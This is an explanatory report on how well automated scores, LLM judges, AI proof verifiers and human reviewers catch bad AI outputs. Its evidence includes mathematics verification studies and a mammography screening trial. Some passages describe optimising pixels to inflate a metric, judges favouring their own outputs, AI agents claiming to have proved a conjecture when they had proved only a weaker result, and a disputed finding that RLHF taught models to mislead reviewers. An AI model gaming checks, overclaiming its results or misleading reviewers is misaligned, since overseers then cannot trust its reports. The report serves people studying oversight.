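where *g*ᵢ is the effect on the score of raising the *i*-th colour value by one level. Anyone who can run the metric's network can calculate these effects and then change each value in whichever direction raises the score.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, and changing any one value by one level moves the quality score by only 0.00001 points on a scale of 100. Changing all three million values by two levels, each in the direction that raises the score, would add a predicted 60 points, yet the change would be very hard to see. If the directions were random, the effects would almost cancel, and the score would typically move by less than 0.04 points. A test with ordinary noise can therefore miss the weakness. A real metric is not this simple, so the actual gain would differ from the prediction.

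The danger depends on how a system uses the score. A system that only picks the best of 100 ordinary photographs is very unlikely to encounter a pattern that raises the score but harms the image. If it instead adjusts pixels to raise the score, or trains an image generator to do so, every step favors changes that raise the score. Comparing the result with an original picture gives some protection, because every added change is also a difference from the original, but a newly generated image has no original.

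### When a language model is the judge

An LLM judge can be told which language the user wanted, but it still has to find the errors without a correct answer to compare against. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, give the example of a German translation of "I've wanted to fly since I was a child" that used a word for "since" that means "because". When asked to mark the errors, Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong marking about 2,900 times the probability of the human one. They got better results by sampling up to 256 markings and keeping the one most similar to the others. This method corrects unstable judgments, but not mistakes that the model makes nearly every time.

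Using a judge to select outputs also inflates the scores that judge gives them. Pombal's team repeated its experiment on Chinese-to-English translations with two language models trained to evaluate text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore.

| How the translation was chosen | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ordinary output | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Selection by Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.8 | 47.0 |
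| Selection by InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.0 | 47.2 |

Higher is better in every column. Each judge's scores rose a lot when it chose the translations and a little when the other judge chose them, while both translation metrics fell. A team that used one judge to select and the other to evaluate would have concluded that selection had helped. Without human ratings for these translations, the table can't show whether the judges or the metrics are right, but it shows that a second LLM judge is not necessarily an independent check.

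A capable model can also miss an obvious fault when its instructions direct its attention elsewhere. Kanojia's team gave GPT-5.5 the source text, the three best candidates and their quality scores, and asked it to correct the selected translation. With the first two versions of the instructions, it rewrote more than 99% of the documents but left 21 and 24 of the 154 flagged documents, respectively, in the wrong language. At most nine in each case could be Indonesian false alarms. When new instructions named the target language and the language most easily confused with it, only one flagged document remained apart from the Indonesian ones. The model could fix the error, so the quality scores or the vague instructions had probably misled it.

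*Self-preference* is a further problem when a model judges its own outputs. Pombal's and Kanojia's teams both cite work by Panickssery and others in which LLM judges favoured their own outputs over equally good outputs from other models. This bias matters most when a gate compares several generators, because it gives the judge's own model an unfair advantage. If all the outputs come from one model and the bias raises every score by the same amount, their order stays the same but more of them pass a fixed threshold.

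A similar advantage can arise without a judge. Kanojia's final collection served as references for scoring other systems, and GPT-5.5 had written 23% of it. GPT-5.5 ranked first by word overlap with these references, but human raters ranked it eighth. The team recorded which model wrote each reference, so later users can leave out a model's own texts when they evaluate it.

### Checkers that share errors

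Self-preference concerns outputs of equal quality. A separate danger is that a model will fail to detect its own mistakes, and a related model may miss the same ones. The usual remedy is to add a second checker, but how much that helps depends on whether the two fail on the same outputs.

Suppose that a gate releases an output only if two checkers both pass it, and that each checker passes 10% of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both pass a bad output 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both pass 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, for two checkers with the same false-pass rate *f* and a correlation ρ between their mistakes, the share of bad outputs that pass both is

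*f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*).

| Correlation between the checkers' mistakes | Bad outputs that pass both | Out of 1,000 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The second checker also rejects good outputs. If each checker independently rejects 5% of them, the two together reject almost 10%. A team can't tell from the separate error rates whether the second checker catches enough additional bad outputs to justify losing these good ones. It needs to run both checkers on outputs it knows are bad and count how many pass both.

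Adding checkers does not solve the problem if they all miss some of the same errors. If every available model accepts the same 8% of bad outputs, at least 8% of bad outputs will pass however many models vote. In Iyengar's mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, that share would have been about 15%.

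Choosing a checker by how well it solves problems is also unreliable. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, used multiple-choice questions on which many AI models had disagreed. Two models, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Each then read the answers and justifications of a third model, Haiku-5-5, and gave a final answer. The number of right answers after review is

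original right answers + errors repaired − right answers spoiled.

| | No review | Haiku-4-5 as reviewer | GPT-5.4-mini as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | – | 98 | 93 |
| Right answers spoiled | – | 122 | 66 |
| Final right answers | 786 | 762 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini repaired almost the same number of errors as reviewers, but Haiku-4-5 changed nearly twice as many right answers to wrong ones. Using it as a reviewer was worse than having no review. Bias toward a related model can't explain this result, because Haiku-4-5 overturned more of the other Haiku model's right answers than GPT-5.4-mini did. The more important skill here was leaving right answers alone, which a test of independent problem-solving does not measure.

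Across four such comparisons, choosing the procedure by its results after review, with no review as an option, made final answers to new questions 2.94 percentage points more accurate than choosing it by stand-alone accuracy. In a second study, on short numerical reports, it made no difference. The reviewers there were one small model with three sets of instructions, so there was less to choose between.

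Bui and Mai's third study shows that agreement can be a misleading sign of quality. A model wrote 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts in Singapore. One procedure kept the figure the model quoted in its report, and the other copied the latest result from the model's calculations. The two procedures gave the same figure in 43 of the 48 reports, but recomputing all 48 from the source data showed that each procedure was right in only 8.

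An exception-review gate that sent only disagreements to a person would have released the other 43 reports unread. At most 8 of those could have been right, so at least 35 were wrong, a selective risk of at least 81%. Both procedures relied on the same model's choice of what to calculate, so when that choice was wrong, both produced the same wrong figure.

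## What happened when AI verifiers filtered mathematics before experts read it?

The results ranged from poor to very good. One AI verifier screened answers to 700 open problems. About two-thirds of the answers it passed were wrong, and most of the correct ones did not solve the intended problem. A stricter verifier passed only 17 proofs, and experts accepted all of them. A newer method catches more bad proofs while rejecting few good ones, and has found mistakes in papers that other AI reviewers had cleared.

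Mathematics is a good test of a quality gate because experts can usually settle whether a proof is right. They can therefore count a proof that passes the gate as a success or a false pass, which is much harder to do with a translation or an essay. The gate here shortlists proofs for review, since AI systems write many candidates and only a handful of specialists can check them.

### 700 open problems

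The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a public database of them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened when a team led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, a research agent with a built-in verifier:

1. The verifier passed answers to 212 problems.
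2. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these down to 27 for close study.
3. Specialists examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.
4. The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212 answers, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 solved the problem as intended.

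The selective risk was therefore 68.5% if a technically correct proof counts as good, and 93.5% if the proof must also answer the intended question. People looked at about 16 answers for each useful one.

If all 488 answers that Aletheia held back were wrong, its verifier stopped 78% of the wrong answers. But right answers were so rare that the wrong answers it let through still outnumbered them two to one. The same effect limits pass/fail checkers on hard problems.

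Nobody graded the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so the number of correct answers among them is unknown. If 2% were technically correct, the verifier rejected about 10 of 73 correct answers, or 14%. If 10% were, it rejected about 49 of 112, or 44%. The quick first round of human grading may also have rejected some correct answers, since the team accepted less reliable judgments there to save the specialists' time.

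The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point show that a verifier can accept a valid proof that answers the wrong question. Most of these answers came from ambiguous terms, and better instructions could have prevented them. Bloom's website explains which definitions it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations, so Aletheia often chose another valid meaning that made the problem easy.

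They would not have helped with Erdős-75, where Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard problem exactly as the website stated it. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had stated it incorrectly there.

Of the 13 useful answers, eight were to problems already solved in the literature. The other five seemed new, though three of them solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would make a research paper on its own. Finding out whether an answer was new and addressed the intended question took longer than checking the proof, so even a perfect proof verifier would have left most of the work to people.

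### Seventeen proofs that experts accepted

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a system that also writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects with no known solution, and the system solved five of them without human help during the runs. With GPT-5.5 both writing and checking, it produced 214 candidate proofs. The verifier passed 17, and the experts who had proposed the projects accepted all 17.

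Zero errors in 17 proofs is consistent with a true selective risk of up to 16%, by the binomial bound at 95% confidence. This bound may be too optimistic because it assumes 17 independent tests. Only five projects were solved, so several of the proofs probably concerned the same project. With only five independent tests, the bound would be 45%.

Chance can't explain the difference between the two studies, though. If each passed proof had a 31.5% chance of being right, as in the Erdős study, the probability of 17 right in a row would be about 3 in a billion.

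QED's checks are probably part of the explanation. Its verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof, without the reasoning that led to it. It first compares the problem statement word by word with the original, because models sometimes make a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. It also checks that cited theorems exist and match what the proof needs. A second stage checks the argument step by step. The prover must mark the hardest original steps, because An's team had found that models tend to skip these with phrases such as "clearly".

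In an early version, the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls. This led to more false passes, which the team attributed to tendencies shared by the writer and checker. But when GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked proofs, all 17 that passed were correct. The checker therefore does not always need to be a different model, and the more structured checks may have compensated for using the same one.

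QED's questions were also better, because experts proposed them for this purpose and could recognise whether a proof answered what they had meant. QED's word-by-word comparison would not have caught the mistake in Erdős-75, because the original statement was wrong. QED also used a newer model and passed only 8% of its candidates, while Aletheia returned answers to 30% of its problems. These percentages are not directly comparable, because QED can write many candidates for one problem. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

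The experts' verdicts on the 17 passes give no information about how many of the 197 rejected candidates were right.

### Limiting lost discoveries first

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set a limit on the share of good candidate proofs that the verifier may reject, such as 5%. The verifier should reject as many bad candidates as possible within that limit. They call this *one-sided verification*, and it follows a principle that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out in 1933.

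The benefit to reviewers depends on how rare good candidates are. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are good, *r* the share of bad ones that the verifier rejects, and *a* the share of good ones that it rejects. The number of candidates that people must read for each good one they find is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *a*)).

The 1 is the good candidate, and the fraction is the number of bad ones people read along with it. Suppose that 2% of candidates are good. Without a verifier, people read 50 candidates for each good one. With a verifier that rejects 5% of the good candidates and 35.9% of the bad ones, they read about 34. If it rejects 58.0% of the bad ones instead, they read about 23.

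Minimising this number without a limit on lost discoveries would be a mistake. A verifier that rejects 90% of bad candidates and half of the good ones reduces the number to about 11, but it also loses half the discoveries.

The figures of 35.9% and 58.0% come from the team's experiments. The lower one is for a standard method, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the share of votes against it becomes the score. The higher one is for the team's own system, OSVerify, which splits the job in two:

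- The *proposer* looks for possible errors. It reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, with the full text always available, and lists anything that might be wrong.
- The *validator* takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.

The system scores a proof by the highest share of "serious" votes that any proposed error receives, and rejects the proof if that share reaches a threshold. The idea is that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. On research-level proofs, the same small model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people labelled the proofs while GPT-6 Astra labelled the errors.

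Taking the highest share can reject a good proof because of a single confirmed false alarm. If the proposer raises ten false alarms and the validator independently confirms each with a probability of 1%, the chance of rejecting a good proof is almost 10%. The validator therefore has to make fewer mistakes when the proposer is more thorough. Nie's team also trained a version of the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors.

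The team tested these methods on three sets of proofs. It deliberately used weak models as verifiers to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the table gives the share of bad proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the good ones.

| Method | Putnam100 (university competition) | Hard2Verify (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
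|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify cut the number of bad proofs that people would have to read by an average of 46% compared with voting. On the research proofs, the standard voting method did not reject more bad proofs with 64 votes than with 16.

The results for Putnam100 may be too favourable. All its good proofs are official human solutions and all its bad ones came from AI models, so a verifier could score better by recognising the style. Training improved the validator most on Putnam100 and not at all on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the good and the bad proofs. But the team suggests that the validator didn't improve on Hard2Verify because it was already confirming nearly everything the proposer could find there before training.

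A more general problem is that the team chose the thresholds on the same proofs it used to measure performance. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 good proofs, so a 5% limit on rejecting good proofs allows one rejection. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, one rejection in 35 would be compatible with a true rejection rate of 13%.

In one test, the team used separate data, 100 other official Putnam solutions, to set a threshold that should reject at most 5% of good proofs, with 90% confidence. OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 good proofs and 45 of 58 bad ones (77.6%). Voting rejected nothing, because all 16 judgments had gone against too many of the good solutions for any threshold to be safe. This supports the method for competition problems. For research problems, a team would need at least 45 proofs known to be good to certify a 5% limit with this procedure, and the research set has too few.

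Even expert labels contain errors. Specialists with PhD-level training had marked every step of 42 Hard2Verify solutions as correct. Nie's team re-examined them and found that five were wrong, including one that relied on a theorem that does not exist. Another expert confirmed that all five were wrong.

### Mistakes that earlier AI reviews had missed

The team also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve an important problem. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions stood after revision.

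OSVerify did well as a reviewer, but if it had discarded every paper with a nontrivial mistake, it would have discarded 11 whose main results were right. For long proofs, it makes more sense to send the objections back to the writer and ask for a repair than to reject the proof.

There are so many AI-generated mathematics papers that some filter is necessary. Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, after an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, the company had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen, and these 17 include only manuscripts in which someone had already found a reason for a change.

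A proof of the Manin constant conjecture is a more detailed example. The Manin constant is a number attached to certain elliptic curves, which are equations important in number theory. The conjecture, from 1971, is that this number always equals 1 or −1. In *On the Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved it with the help of several AI models and recorded how they did so.

The AI agents first claimed to have solved the conjecture, but the mathematicians saw that they had proved only a weaker statement. After more prompting, the models produced a full proof. Chi then had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 check a version of it 12 times, and none of the checks reported a mistake. But when Liu ran OSVerify with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a false claim that affected three places in the proof. It also suggested a fix, and the theorem still held.

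If each of the 12 clean reviews had an independent 50% chance of catching the mistake, all 12 would miss it only once in about 4,000 cases. Either each review had a much lower chance, or the reviews shared a blind spot, as the judges in Iyengar's mathematics test did. An older model found the mistake, which suggests that the method of checking mattered more than the strength of the model. But this is a single case, and Liu helped to write both the proof and the paper on OSVerify.

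Liu also describes a case with more serious errors. OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof that another AI system had already reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that again invalidated the proof.

False passes do more harm when a system builds on its own results. Danus, a system that Liu helped develop, has AI agents prove many small facts, and each fact that passes a verifier becomes available for later proofs. In one run it collected 3,157 facts, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. If 1 in 1,000 passed facts were wrong, independently of the others, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 499 was wrong. Liu reports that the Danus verifier occasionally passes false statements.

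### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant avoids much of this uncertainty. In Lean, the most widely used one in these studies, a person or an AI model writes the statement and proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. It is practically impossible for an invalid proof of the statement as written to pass. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude, came as a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any team of reviewers could have read.

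Formal checking in Lean passes almost no incorrect arguments, but it may reject many correct ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use Lean to grade AI models on 68 open Erdős problems, and they note that a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. The argument may depend on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, and formalizing them can take more work than formalizing the argument itself. Some research can't even be stated with the library's existing definitions.

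Formal checking also leaves people to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. Adamczewski and Bloom's software requires each submission to prove exactly the statement they supply, so a model can't change the problem. Bloom still had to confirm that the statements an AI system had translated into Lean matched the originals. Another Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set. An earlier AI agent disproved the claim under one meaning of "density" and proved it under a second, and the question is still open under a third. Feng and colleagues conclude that formal checking would not have helped with their misread problems or with finding earlier solutions.

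A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, although the written proof was still wrong.

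The same team compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written version needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest formal version needs five. Lean checked the theorem, so it is correct, but a mathematician who uses the stronger written estimate elsewhere can't rely on that check. Bastounis and colleagues say that people still need to review the written proof, though they do not claim it is wrong.

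### Research proposals

Much of what reviewers read has no proof to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each model chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. Random guessing would do as well on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and the figure belongs to the best of several models, so it probably overstates that model's skill (the optimizer's curse). *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and the third scored below it. A gate with such a score would discard good proposals almost as often as bad ones. Its errors would also be harder to establish than a proof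 verifier's, because people would disagree with the experts' labels on almost a quarter of the pairs.

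## Do human reviewers catch the errors that a quality score lets through?

Reviewers catch some of the errors that a quality score lets through, but in several laboratory tests they caught fewer than half. The best evidence from a real gate is more encouraging. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists guided by an AI risk score found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, though a person still read every scan. A gate can make reviewers less effective, because they may defer to its score, lose vigilance when errors become rare, or be left with only the errors that are hardest to see.

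### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening ...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. An AI system gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

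*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up, which revealed the *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
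| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim.

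The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have surfaced within two years. Many were small invasive tumours, and finding them early may save lives, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

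Two features made this gate much safer than one that releases outputs unread. A woman with a wrongly low score had no second reader, but one radiologist still looked at her scan. Missed cancers also tended to be found later, so the researchers could count them, whereas a wrong occupation code on a census record has no such follow-up.

Reading every scan took a lot of time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, reported six cancers among 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. That is about one cancer per 5,000 scans, or 100 hours of reading per cancer at the team's assumed speed of 50 scans an hour. Releasing these scans unread would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers that screening found.

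The score was worse at identifying the cancers that people miss. Lång's team cites retrospective studies of the same AI version in which scans scoring 10 included 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. This is partly because many interval cancers show no clear signs on the earlier scan. Still, a low score is less reassuring for hard cases than the score's overall record suggests.

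The trial tested the gate together with the marks on suspicious areas, so it can't separate their effects. The marks may have made up for cancers missed by having one reader instead of two. Two national programmes in other countries have also reported good results, though neither result came from a randomised trial. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and Denmark's programme found more cancers with 33.5% less reading.

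### Deference to a displayed score

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer when a careful check would have exposed it. The Swedish radiologists could see each scan's risk score as they read. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, and expected readers to look harder when it was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. But readers switched on the marks only after finishing their own reading.

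The radiologists were told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of this group, so they did not simply obey high scores. The number of false alarms barely changed. Deference to low scores is harder to detect because it would show up only as interval cancers among women with low scores. The overall interval cancer rate is somewhat reassuring, but Lång's team warned that reliance on the AI could grow over time.

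*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, found much more harmful deference. In it, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label correctly reflected whether the advice was right (high confidence if right, low if wrong), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

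The team also measured automation bias by dividing how likely people were to drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one by how likely they were to keep it. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence. However, people also often rejected right advice when it came with low confidence.

Fregosi's team calls the matching labels "calibrated", but the labels separated right advice from wrong perfectly, which a calibrated score doesn't have to do. This matters for a gate because every false pass has a high score. A reviewer who sees that score is in the same position as someone who gets wrong advice labelled as high-confidence.

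Better calibration may not be enough even when reviewers use the score sensibly. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that a perfectly calibrated score can mislead a reviewer who has private information. Suppose a reviewer doubts half of the outputs at each score. Among outputs that score 0.8, all of those the reviewer trusts are right, and 60% of those the reviewer doubts are right. Among outputs that score 0.7, 70% are right whether or not the reviewer doubts them. The score is calibrated, but a reviewer who doubts an output should trust it more if it scores 0.7 than if it scores 0.8. Few people would discover that rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence, which requires recording that confidence first.

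Trained professionals can defer as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which people anchored on a displayed risk score without becoming more accurate in their decisions.

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that tested this kind of forced reflection with 199 participants. It made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers, which explanations had not done, but they still accepted some. It mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. Fregosi's participants also answered first, and many still deferred to the AI.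 Reviewers may therefore need to record a first verdict that they cannot change, with someone else settling any disagreement between that verdict and the score.

Reviewers can sometimes tell whether an output scored high or low even when the number is hidden. They know that every item in a queue of only flagged outputs scored low, and that every item on a shortlist scored high. A team that wants independent judgments has to mix in outputs from the other side of the threshold.

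### Errors that become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology tasks. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share, and raised more false alarms, when cancerous cells were more common.

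Asking more people did not solve the problem. If each reviewer independently has a probability *p* of being right, the majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

A majority of three reviewers is right more often than a single reviewer only when *p*, the chance that a single reviewer is right, is above one half. With a miss rate of 51.1%, *p* for cancerous cells is 48.9%, and the majority of three is right 48.4% of the time. In the experiment, the miss rate at 10% prevalence also rose as the team combined more votes. A second and third reviewer can therefore add cost without catching more rare errors.

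How often reviewers see errors depends on which outputs the gate sends them. In the exception-review example at the start, 10% of all outputs were wrong, but 80 of the 170 sent to reviewers were wrong, or 47%. That gate should make reviewers more alert. Jarmak describes a 2025 test by Kale and others, in a simulated setting with misbehaving AI agents, that is consistent with this. Sending people selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with spreading their attention over everything, at the same rate of false alarms.

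The effect makes it harder for reviewers to catch errors in outputs that have passed an accurate quality check, such as a good shortlist or a sample of the released outputs. Among the first 80,000 women in the mammography trial, radiologists found about one cancer in every 14 scans that scored 10, and one in every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

A gate can reduce the errors that remain after review even if reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose it cuts the error rate in what reviewers read from 10% to 2%, but their miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%. The error rate after review falls from 3% to 1.2%, which is still twice the 0.6% that a team would predict from the old miss rate. If the gate had only halved the errors, the doubled miss rate would have cancelled the gain.

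Higher volume can also cancel the gain from better screening. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while its applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. It also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

Epping's team tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. This was real labelling work, although no AI score selected the images. The 290 participants received immediate feedback on a third of the images. Throughout the study, one in five of the remaining images was cancerous. When the feedback images had the same proportion, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

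A reviewing team could do the same by planting known errors in the queue and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Reviewers would then spend time on outputs whose quality is already known, and they would reject more good outputs. Those rejections matter most for a shortlist, where good outputs may be scarce.

The platform experiment also found a way to reduce misses without changing the mix. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the team corrected these probabilities using the images with known answers. The correction turns a probability *p* into *f* by the rule

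ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β,

where α and β are constants fitted to past answers. If α and β are both 1, for example, a stated 40% becomes 64%, so an image that reviewers would have passed as normal now counts as cancerous. The team corrected each person's answers first, then the average of nine people's. With the ordinary mix of feedback images, groups of nine voting yes or no missed 28% of cancerous cells, while the corrected averages missed about 9%, with false alarms of only about 3%. The second correction was essential, because correcting individuals alone raised their miss rate to around 60%.

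### Errors that look right

A gate can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch even if the reviewers work as well as before. Suppose that 50 of 100 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60 in all. If a gate first removes 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain, and the reviewer catches 21 of those 50, or 42%.

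The gate and reviewer together miss 29 errors, fewer than the 40 the reviewer misses alone. But a team that tested its reviewers on ordinary outputs would expect only 20 misses. The extra misses occur because the gate's and reviewer's mistakes are correlated, as they can be with two AI checkers. A reviewer's catch rate is therefore informative only if the team measures it on errors that have passed the gate.

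*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that came close to testing this. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

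Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the misses. Time was a better sign, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%. The study had no group without automatic checks, so it doesn't show how much the passing result contributed to the misses.

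A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They had fixed 39% before seeing any failure, and the rate should have returned to about that level if the extra care had merely worn off, so luck probably explains part of the drop. Feedback looks more promising, because the share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had performed, though practice may account for some of the rise.

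Doctors also miss many errors in fluent text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and others in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. No gate had selected these messages, so the result shows how weak ordinary review can be before a gate removes the easier errors.

Training that rewards a model for outputs people approve of may add to the problem. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The team gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training did not make the model more accurate, but Wen and colleagues reported that people's rate of accepting wrong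 answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and 18.3% for programs.

That evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they do dispute that these experiments demonstrate it.

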